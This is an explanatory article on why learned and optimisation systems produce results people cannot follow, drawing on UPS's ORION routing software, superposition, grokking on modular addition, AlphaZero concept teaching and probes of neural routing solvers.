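# Why learned systems can produce results whose reasoning people cannot follow, and what this means for trust

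## What does it mean that nobody can follow a machine's reasoning?

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program without writing out its rules. Programmers choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure, called training, then changes those numbers, case after case, until the program's answers are close to the right ones. The finished program is called a learned model. Learned models read handwriting, score loan applications, forecast demand and write text. With the larger models, nobody can fully explain why a particular input led to a particular answer, not even the people who built them. This is usually called opacity.

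Aeon's *Our world is a black box* uses handwritten digits to contrast machine learning with traditional programming. A traditional programmer tells the computer that a 1 is an upright stroke and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. Real handwriting often breaks these rules, so the program misreads many digits. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of pictures of digits with the right answers, and training produces a program in which no line describes an 8.

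As a small example of training, suppose a delivery company predicts how many minutes a driver will spend at a stop with the formula minutes = *w* × parcels. The parameter *w* starts at 2. After each recorded stop, the training procedure multiplies the error (actual minutes minus predicted minutes) by the number of parcels and by 0.05, then adds the result to *w*. The first stop has 3 parcels and takes 9 minutes. The formula predicts 6, so the error is 3, and *w* rises by 0.05 × 3 × 3 = 0.45, to 2.45. The next stop has 2 parcels and takes 8 minutes. The formula now predicts 4.9, so the error is 3.1, and *w* rises by 0.05 × 3.1 × 2 = 0.31, to 2.76.

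Anyone can understand this model, because *w* is the number of minutes per parcel. A similar procedure produces a neural network, the kind of learned model behind most recent systems. But a neural network can have billions of parameters, arranged in layers that feed into one another, and hardly any of them represent anything as plain as minutes per parcel.

### The order of 120 stops

Even without learning, a result can be impossible for anyone to follow because there are too many possibilities to check. A delivery van with three stops can visit them in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and one with six stops can visit them in 720. For *n* stops the count is *n*! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and for 120 stops it is about 6.7 × 10^198, a number with 199 digits. Noyes (2014), in *The shortest distance between two points?*, reported the same digit count from the American parcel company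 UPS, whose drivers typically made between 120 and 175 deliveries a day. The company's routing software examined about 200,000 possibilities per route in about three seconds, a negligible share of the total.

A result can be easy to follow even when it is one of a huge number of possibilities. A list of 120 names, like a route with 120 stops, has 120! possible orders, but a child can check that the list is alphabetical. Routes are harder because no such simple rule picks out the best one. Moving a single stop changes the arrival time at every stop after it, and some of those customers have deadlines. Computer scientists know of no method that always finds the best route quickly.

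Intuition can mislead even on a delivery route with two stops. Customer A is 10 minutes down a road from the depot, and customer B is 20 minutes down the same road. A opens at minute 30, and B accepts deliveries only until minute 25. If handing over a parcel takes no time, a driver who stops at A first arrives at minute 10, waits 20 minutes, reaches B at minute 40, which is 15 minutes late, and returns to the depot at minute 60. A driver who passes A and goes to B first arrives there at minute 20, reaches A at minute 30 as it opens, and returns to the depot at minute 40.

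Both drivers spend 40 minutes driving, and their routes are equally long on a map. The only difference comes from the opening hours, which the map does not show. Someone standing outside A at minute 10 sees a van drive past with A's parcel in it, which looks like a mistake but is the right decision.

The explanation here takes one sentence, but on a round of 120 stops there may be no short explanation. The reason for passing A might be a deadline at the seventieth stop, which is tight only because of a detour at the fortieth. That detour, in turn, saves a second trip across town in the afternoon.

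### ORION

UPS had this problem with ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), the software that gives its American drivers their order of stops each day. The fullest account is *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), by the developers, Holland, Levis and colleagues. All five worked for UPS and had reason to present their prize-winning project well, but they are frank about what went wrong.

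Since the 1970s, UPS engineers had drawn up a "base route" for each district, a continuous path along its streets that stayed in force for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it, using their judgment, and loaders packed the vans in the same order. The first version of ORION ignored all this and computed only the cheapest order of stops that met every delivery deadline. The developers followed the computed routes in a car to see whether a driver could carry them out, and after several months they concluded that drivers could not use them. Testing stopped, and the team had 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

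The routes changed shape from day to day, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels that loaders had packed in another order. Some businesses would have received deliveries late in the afternoon, when the driver was due to collect from them. The maps also put customers in the wrong places. In Nautilus' *Unhappy Truckers and Other Algorithmic Problems*, Bob Santilli, one of the developers, distinguished a "feasible" solution, which meets all the mathematical constraints, from an "implementable" one, which a person can carry out.

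For the second version the team built routes by hand, spending months on a single round before adding a few more. They had little else to go on. UPS had delivered parcels for about a century, but few rules defined what a good route was. The key idea that came out of this work was to put the base route back in. From past deliveries the developers worked out how early and how late in the day's order each customer usually came, and they made ORION charge a penalty for going outside that range. The program then looks for the route with the lowest total of four things:

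travel cost + cost of waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for unusual position in the order

Penalties added to a route's total discourage left turns and zigzagging across busy streets. To find a route with a low total, the program repeatedly rearranges parts of an existing route and compares the totals. One of its techniques, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a change that makes the route worse, which helps the search escape from routes that no small change can improve.

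In the two-stop example, serving A first takes the same amount of driving but adds 20 minutes of waiting and 15 minutes of lateness. But if A had been the first stop for years, driving past it would incur a position penalty, and the outcome would depend on the penalties UPS had set for lateness and for changing the usual order. The second version of ORION gave up some theoretical savings so that drivers would recognise their rounds.

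ORION's routes still surprised people. During a demonstration ride in October 2007, the vice president of industrial engineering stopped halfway and asked whether the company had spent years teaching drivers the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. Jack Levis, who championed the project, said in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that ORION might have a driver go right past three deliveries. "Drivers hate that," he said. On a July 2016 ride for Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, a reporter saw the van pass several houses with parcels due because ORION had calculated that coming back later would be cheaper. On the road, drivers at that time saw only the sequence of stops, without the map that route planners had.

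Some odd instructions were mistakes. *Meet ORION*, from Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the drivers' union, lists reports of routes that served both sides of a divided road no van could cross, or that sent drivers the wrong way down a one-way street. A one-way street is easy to spot, but in less obvious cases a driver whose screen shows only the next address cannot tell a good detour from a mistake in the map. UPS let drivers depart from the sequence, though how well workers use such freedom is a separate question.

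ORION's roll-out was long and expensive. At the first full test site in 2008, a centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers, overall results did not improve until extra staff had corrected the data and trained the drivers. Later, 700 people worked full time on deployment, with 100 more in support, and needed about six days to prepare a single route. Levis told Chiappinelli that he estimated deployment took about twice the effort of building the system. Holland and colleagues put the total cost at $295 million and the savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. They expected annual savings of $300–400 million, with 100 million fewer miles driven, once all 55,000 drivers were using ORION. These are company figures, checked by a UPS group that had no stake in the project and reported to the chief financial officer. No outsider appears to have audited them. The developers do not claim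 that the routes are the best possible. They write that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better.

Engineers wrote ORION's method, choosing the four costs, the penalties and the ways of rearranging a route. Delivery records supplied limits based on customers' usual positions, but planners could read and change them. (This describes the 2016 system; UPS later added directions that change during the day.) ORION's routes were therefore hard to follow because of the size of the search, not because of learning.

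Even the method's developers could not read the reason for a route off the screen. When a planner wanted to know why something odd had happened, a key press sent the data to the operations research group, who could find the answer by analysing the solution with programs built for the purpose. UPS had also made a game to convince its managers that software could find cheaper routes. The player picks the next stop, the computer optimises the order of the remaining stops, and the game shows the total cost. Anybody who asks "why not stop at A?" can choose A and see how much more the day would cost.

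### Where opacity comes from

ORION also shows that opacity has several sources, which call for different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished some of them in a 2016 article on machine learning. According to DataEthics, two of these are deliberate secrecy by companies or states and technical illiteracy, where the reader lacks the training to understand the program.

Both were present at UPS. The company patented much of the system but kept the details of the algorithm as a trade secret. Few of the planners had any training in operations research, and the developers hid the complexity behind simple screens so that users would not feel intimidated. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, observed that banks and insurers also treat their models as property, and that tax, police and airport security departments keep theirs secret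 too. Secrecy can serve more than commercial advantage, since people who know which signs a tax inspector's model looks for can avoid showing them. Still, disclosing a model to a regulator would end the secrecy for that regulator, and an expert can make up for a reader's lack of training.

Neither helps with the size of a search. An expert with ORION's complete code still cannot check 10^198 routes one by one. Mathematics can sometimes make this unnecessary. In 2006 a team led by the mathematician William Cook found a shortest possible tour of 85,900 points. Nautilus reports that almost all of the computation went into proving that no shorter tour exists. Nobody followed that computation step by step either, but its result holds for every possible tour, including those that no computer ever listed.

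Learning adds a difficulty of its own. If a company publishes every parameter of a neural network, specialists can repeat the calculation exactly and get the same answer, but they still lack a description of its multiplications in terms of roads, deadlines or anything else they know about. De Laat wrote in 2017 that people can see all the weights in a finished model, the parameters that connect one layer of the network to the next, but cannot tell from them how much each input contributed to the result. He called such models black boxes for "laymen and experts alike". Researchers have since learned to read parts of some networks, but this remains hard, partly because a network can store several features in the same group of neurons, an arrangement known as superposition.

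With ORION, someone decided that lateness should cost money and how much. In a neural network, people write the form of the calculation and the training procedure, but the working rules come out of training, so no author can explain them. A system can also be hard to follow for several reasons at once. A dispatcher with no technical background might use a neural routing solver (a network trained to build delivery routes, usually one stop at a time) from a vendor who will not disclose how it works. Disclosure would leave most of the problem in place, because the dispatcher would still lack the technical background and the learned rules would still have no author to explain them.

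### Two questions about a learned model

"Why did it do that?" can mean two things. A dispatcher who asks it usually wants to know what about today's parcels produced today's route. A model is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. An auditor may instead want to know how the model came to be the way it is and which past cases shaped it. A model is *training-opaque* when experts cannot say how its training data produced its parameters.

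People may be able to follow a model's inference but not its training. Inference is clear in the formula with the single parameter *w*, which multiplies the number of parcels by the minutes per parcel. But the value of *w* depends on the order of the training cases. With the 3-parcel stop first and the 2-parcel stop second, *w* ended at 2.76. In the opposite order, it goes from 2 to 2.40 and then to 2.67. With two stops, anyone can redo the sums and see why. After training on a million stops in a shuffled order that nobody recorded, no one could explain the exact value of *w*, although everyone would still know that it means minutes per parcel.

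A very large decision tree is the reverse case, since its training is fairly clear but its behaviour as a whole is not. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a parcel is due before noon and, if so, whether the address is a business. In the standard method de Laat describes, the training procedure looks at the cases that reach a branch and picks the question that best separates them into their classes. An expert with the data can recompute any one branch and see why it is there, but a tree with a million branches is too big for anyone to take in.

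Large neural networks are opaque in both ways, and answering one question does not settle the other. If a company used to give its newest drivers the worst rounds, a model trained on its old records may do the same. A list of the inputs behind one driver's assignment might show nothing wrong, even though the fault lies in the records.

### Readable models and later explanations

De Laat describes two ways of making a learned model's decisions understandable. One is to restrict the model from the start to a form people can read. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues did this with short lists of if-then rules, including one for predicting strokes. A dispatcher's list might begin "if the parcel is due before 10, deliver it first; otherwise, if the customer is a business, deliver before noon". Such a model is *interpretable*, meaning that the rules a person reads are the rules that produce the output.

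The other way is to leave the model as it is and explain its decisions afterwards, which is called *post-hoc explanation*. One of de Laat's examples is Quantitative Input Influence, a set of measures that estimate how much each input contributed to a result such as a refused loan. Another method finds the borderline cases nearest to the applicant, which shows how close the decision was to going the other way. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation, the two may not match. How closely they match is called the explanation's *faithfulness*.

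An explanation can be true and sensible and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the system reached its result. Imagine that a neural network plans the two-stop round and sends the van past A. A second program explains that A does not open until minute 30. This is true and a good reason to drive past, but the network may have no parameters that respond to A's opening time. It may have sent the van past because today is Tuesday, and vans in the training records nearly always drove past that address on Tuesdays. On most days nobody would notice the difference. But if A opened at minute 5 one Tuesday, a dispatcher who believed the explanation would expect the van to stop there on the way out, and the network would send it past again.

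## Why does training produce computations that people cannot read?

Nearly all neural networks are trained with some version of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusted *w* in the delivery example. It needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the model is. For the delivery formula, the loss at a stop can be half the square of the error. With *w* at 2, the first stop (3 parcels, 9 minutes) has an error of 3 and a loss of ½ × 3² = 4.5.

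Next, the procedure works out how the loss would change if *w* changed slightly. Calculus gives a slope of −(error × parcels), here −9, so raising *w* by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.09. The procedure then moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small multiple of the slope. With a multiple of 0.05, *w* moves from 2 to 2.45, which is the step shown earlier. The prediction for the same stop is now 7.35 minutes, and the loss has dropped from 4.5 to about 1.36.

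A network with a billion parameters has a billion slopes. Backpropagation finds them all in one pass backwards through the layers, and every parameter then moves a little against its own slope. The procedure repeats this on the next batch of cases, often going through the whole training set many times.

This calculation doesn't measure whether a person could read the result. Two models that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one of them is absurd. Suppose the delivery company adds weight to its formula, so that minutes = *a* × parcels + *b* × kilograms. In its records, every parcel weighs 2 kilograms and takes 3 minutes, so any pair for which *a* + 2*b* = 3 fits perfectly. A person would set *a* to 3 and *b* to 0, but the pair that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, it ends at 0.6 and 1.2. From *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, it ends at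 3.8 and −0.4, a model in which each extra kilogram reduces the predicted time by 24 seconds.

All of these models have a loss of zero. Their predictions differ only when the input is a single parcel of 20 kilograms, for which one model predicts 24.6 minutes and another predicts −4.2 minutes.

Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay, but this does not always favour the simplest model. In this example, it favours the pair whose squares have the smallest sum, which is 0.6 and 1.2 (0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8) rather than the 3 and 0 that a person would write (9 + 0 = 9). Engineers can also add a term that rewards a readable form, but ordinary training does not include one.

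Training that does not reward legibility can still produce computations that people can partly read. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The 2022 paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts out of its network, although nothing in training promoted human-like play. So the lack of a reward for legibility does not fully explain why so much of a large network is hard to follow.

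### Five suspected causes

Philosophers and computer scientists have attributed the difficulty of reading neural networks' computations to five properties. The networks are large. They are continuous, because they calculate with smoothly varying quantities instead of yes-or-no facts, and nonlinear, because doubling an input need not double the output. They are "instrumental", in that nobody assigned meanings to their internal numbers in advance. They are also trained incrementally, on small batches of cases whose order can affect the result.

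One way to test whether a property makes computations unreadable is to add it to a small, readable model and see whether people can still read it. Continuity causes no trouble, since minutes = 2.76 × parcels is continuous. Nonlinearity causes little. The most common nonlinear step in a network gives zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, like income tax with a tax-free allowance. A small model also stays readable with one instrumental quantity in the middle, although instrumentality seems a more likely cause because an internal number in a network stands for whatever mixture of inputs training produced. People use mixtures all the time, as when physicists multiply volume by density and call the result mass.

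Size makes a model inference-opaque but not training-opaque, as the decision tree with a million branches showed. Training a model incrementally makes even the one-parameter delivery formula training-opaque once the order of the stops is lost, unless the training method guarantees the same result in any order, as some methods for building trees do. But incremental training cannot make the finished model harder to read. A random draw could in principle produce exactly the same parameters as training did, and the two networks would be equally hard to follow.

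On this account, people cannot follow a model's inference because the model is large, and they cannot follow its training because training proceeds in small steps. The account also suggests a bold hypothesis, that people can follow the inference of any small model.

That hypothesis now looks doubtful because of *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The one for sequences of ten numbers has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and it is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and the researchers could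 not say what they contribute. The largest network they believe they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters.

ARC's strict standard requires an explanation to let someone derive a network's accuracy from its structure, without testing it on examples. The researchers met this standard for a network with 10 parameters, using the parameters' signs and sizes to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. A good dispatcher understands her rounds, but she could not deduce from first principles how often her vans will be late. By that everyday standard, the 432-parameter network is partly understood.

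A densely connected network is much harder to follow than its size suggests. Anyone can use a courier's price list with a million entries, because each price depends on one entry. In a densely connected network, a large share of the parameters affects every answer, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard the network is to follow. ARC's networks are also continuous, nonlinear, instrumental and incremental. Several of these properties may together make a model unreadable even if each is harmless alone. Testing them one at a time cannot rule this out, and ARC's networks are some evidence that it happens.

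Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how networks work, because people designed and built them and know what they are for. They are right that nothing is hidden. ARC's researchers know how their networks learned and have published every parameter, but they still cannot explain from those numbers why the 432-parameter network is right 95 times in 100.

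### Three features in two neurons

Networks are hard to read partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, traces this to superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons. This is possible because each feature is a pattern of values across the neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record three facts about a delivery stop: whether there is a locked gate, a dog or a broken lift. Each fact gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

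- gate = (1, 0)
- dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
- lift = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair lists the values of the first and second neurons. If several facts are true, their arrows add up. To read a fact back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that fact's arrow, adds the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| True at the stop | First neuron | Second neuron | Readouts (gate, dog, lift) | With negatives set to zero |
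|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Lift | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Gate and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one fact is true, the network recovers it exactly. When two are true, it recovers the right two at half strength. When all three are true, the arrows cancel, and the network cannot distinguish the stop from one with no gate, dog or broken lift.

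The first neuron responds to all three facts. Its activation rises for a gate and falls by half as much for a dog or a broken lift. An engineer who watched only this neuron would look in vain for something that dogs and broken lifts have in common. The directions hold all the information, but in a trained network nobody knows them beforehand. Researchers who try to read networks spend much of their effort finding them.

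Sharing two neurons among the three facts produces less error than the readable alternative, which gives the gate and the dog a neuron each and leaves out the lift. Suppose each fact is true at one stop in 100, independently of the others. The readable layer misses every broken lift, so its average squared error is 0.01 per stop. The shared neurons produce errors only when two or more facts coincide, which happens at about 3 stops in 10,000, so their average squared error is about 0.00015. That is about 66 times lower, so training that reduces the loss is likely to produce the mixed neurons.

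Sharing no longer helps when the features are common. If each fact were true at half the stops, the shared arrangement would have an average squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the readable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point more generally, saying that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

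Real networks fit this picture in part. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that InceptionV1, a network for recognising images, has more neurons with several meanings in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. Neurons in the first layer of language models often have a great many meanings. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure that the geometry of their small examples, such as the neat angles between arrows, would also appear in real networks.

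Random starting values, as well as a shortage of neurons, can leave a neuron with several meanings. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that this can happen even when there are more neurons than features. Widening a network therefore might not give each neuron a single meaning. The survey also cites experiments that found neurons dedicated to single high-level features in the middle layers of language models, so the mixing is far from universal.

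### Addition on a circle

A network's method can also be strange in itself, even after researchers have identified its parts. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more.

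The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* goes at an angle of 360° × *k* × *a* / 113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the 113 numbers wind round the circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
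2. It adds the angles of the two numbers with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c* and takes the cosine. For the right answer this leaves a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and gives the answer with the highest total.

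A single circle would not separate the answers well. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, but with *k* = 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. This is because 45 is 8 places from 37, and 8 × 14 = 112, almost one full turn of 113. On other circles 45 scores much lower, so if all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, while 37 gets 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds by putting lengths end to end along a line.

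The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies (the values of *k*) from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with scores from their own formula, the loss on unseen pairs dropped from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The circle method had been growing steadily for some time before accuracy suddenly rose. The jump came when weight decay cleared away the memorised answers. Networks trained without such a penalty did not grok. The penalty helped replace a large table of answers with a compact method, but nothing steered training towards the method that children learn.

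Other networks learn the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, called the method above the "clock" and described another, the "pizza". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), both put the numbers on circles, but a pizza network adds the positions of the two points instead of their angles. On an ordinary clock face, adding an arrow that points to 2 and an arrow that points to 4 gives one that points to 3, halfway between them. This needs no multiplication, but arrows that point to 3 and 9 cancel out. A pizza network's confidence in the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while the distance should matter little for a clock network.

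Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure, which was 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied it to newly trained networks and got values between 0.976 and 0.990, which puts them all on the clock side. The same study found that the clock's formulas account for 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza network. A formula can therefore fit a network rather well and still describe the wrong method, which is a reason to also run experiments such as removing frequencies.

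Researchers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. Changing the training settings can change which method a network learns, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the variants all implement one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles in simple two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting values give some frequencies a head start. If the same holds for the 2023 network, it uses frequencies 14 and 35 because its random starting values happened to favor them.

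Networks larger than toy ones also use circles to add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model adds using several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. It uses the same circles for questions such as which month comes six months after August, even though a circle that repeats every 12 would seem the obvious choice.

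### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can follow the circle method once someone has explained it. It is harder to say whether they can also learn ideas that a machine found first, a question many people began asking because of a game of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. Players could study the move on the board, but they could not learn from it what in the network had favoured that move.

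Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat move 37 as an example of knowledge that a machine has and people lack, and they looked for more such knowledge in AlphaZero. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and chooses one. The researchers compared its representations (the lists of numbers a layer uses to encode each position) along the chosen continuation and along inferior ones. They then searched for candidate concepts, each a direction in these representations that used as few neurons as possible and had a higher readout along the chosen continuation than along the inferior ones.

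To filter out useless candidates, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that rarely picked the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept applied, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training improved its test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

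A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that fitted the representations of AlphaZero's games better than those of human games. Passing this filter shows that a concept is unusual in a sample of recorded games, but a grandmaster might still know it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases, and no two had the same set. In the first phase they solved puzzles unaided. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a label or explanation of the concept. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

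| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to attack a knight. When Black pushes a pawn to chase the bishop away, it retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The seemingly wasted move is useful because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. Some moves later, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. One grandmaster called an idea from this concept useful but "not natural". Across the concept's puzzles, that player went from solving none of four to solving two of four.

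All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. But with 12 puzzles in a phase, each puzzle is worth 8 percentage points, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their counts. If each concept is one observation, 13 whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls cannot give a standard error below about 0.32. The average gain would still pass the usual significance test, but by a smaller margin. A cruder test based only on whether scores rose or fell gives even weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at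 least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show rises about one time in 18.

The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters who spent the second phase on other difficult puzzles might also have improved, through practice or by learning to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas professionally. They call the study a proof of concept, which is about as much as four participants can provide. The results make it plausible that the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero learned from examples alone. They do not provide a reliable estimate of how much these players can learn, or any evidence about weaker players, since all four participants rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. AlphaZero's code and games remain proprietary, so outside researchers can reuse the published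 puzzles but cannot repeat the search that produced them.

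## How much of a trained network can researchers read today?

Neural routing solvers are convenient for studying how much of a trained network researchers can read, because a person can draw a solver's route on a map and compare it with the best route other software finds. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 of these solvers in papers from 2015 to late 2025. Researchers have looked most closely inside three: AM (Attention Model), POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima) and LEHD (Light Encoder, Heavy Decoder).

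In their basic form, all three solve an easier problem than a UPS driver's. One van visits every stop once and returns to where it started, distances are straight lines, and there are no deadlines. The network receives only the coordinates of the stops and builds the route in four steps:

1. It turns each stop's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, the stop's representation.
2. It passes the lists through attention layers. In each layer, every stop's list takes in a weighted mixture of the other stops' lists, so it comes to depend on the whole map.
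3. It gives each unvisited stop a score that depends on where the van is now and where it started.
4. The van goes to the stop with the highest score, and the scoring begins again from there.

The main difference between the networks is when they run their attention layers. AM has three attention layers and POMO has six, and both run them once, before the van moves. Choosing each next stop then takes only a small calculation on lists that no longer change. LEHD runs one layer at the start and six more before every choice, leaving out the stops the van has already visited.

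AM and POMO learned by trial and error, with rewards for short routes, while LEHD learned to copy the next stop from good existing routes.

Neural routing solvers do well on maps of 100 randomly scattered stops. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) measured each network's optimality gap, or how much longer its route is than the best possible one. The average gap was 0.57% for LEHD, 0.85% for POMO and 4.35% for AM.

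### Reading distances with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one fact out of a network's representations, while the network itself stays frozen. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained their first probe to predict the distance between two stops, the van's current one and a possible next one, from the network's representations of them. The probe could only multiply each of the 256 numbers in those representations by a fixed weight and add up the results. A more powerful probe might work out the distance itself from the coordinates, so its success would reveal little about the network.

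A weighted sum of raw coordinates cannot measure how far a stop is from the van. If the van is at kilometre 5 of a straight road, the stops at kilometres 2 and 8 are both 3 kilometres away, but a weighted sum gives them different values unless their positions have zero weight.

The probe's score, R², is the share of the variation in distance that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average distance. On rounds of 20 stops, the probe scored 0.94 on LEHD's final representations but only 0.25 on AM's and 0.20 on POMO's.

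The probe's low scores for distance in AM and POMO were partly due to its form. Both models' last step compares two stops by multiplying their lists number by number, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues added these products to the probe's input, it scored 0.93 for AM and 0.79 for POMO. But the products also raised the score from 0 to 0.71 on AM's representations before any attention layer, which contain little more than the coordinates. Much of POMO's 0.79 may therefore come from the probe's own arithmetic.

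The second probe tested for something closer to a decision, the choice between a good next stop and a short-sighted one. Always driving to the nearest unvisited stop is short-sighted because it often leaves a distant stop for the end. For each of 10,000 maps, Zhang and colleagues computed the best route and a nearest-stop route, then found a point where they diverged. In one example, the van was at stop 4, the nearest stop was 5, and the best route went to 3, so the probe had to tell the good link (4 to 3) from the short-sighted one (4 to 5). To check these labels, the researchers forced the short-sighted link into the route, or banned the good one, and confirmed that the best remaining route was longer.

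The score for this probe, AUC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen good link above a randomly chosen short-sighted one, so 0.5 is a coin toss. These are the results of both probes on 20 stops:

| Representations | Distance (R²) | Distance, with products | Good link (AUC) | Good link, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before attention | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, final | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
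| POMO, final | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, final | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three networks have learned to avoid short-sighted choices. The evidence is good, though a little weaker than it appears in the table, because a classifier given only the length of each link scored 0.64, which is a fairer baseline than chance. With 100 stops and the products included, the scores were 0.76 for AM, 0.80 for POMO and 0.85 for LEHD.

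Distance was generally easiest to read just after the first attention layer and harder in later ones, while the good links became easier to identify. Across the six layers that LEHD runs before each choice, R² for distance fell from 0.999 after the first layer to 0.94 after the last, and AUC for the good links rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

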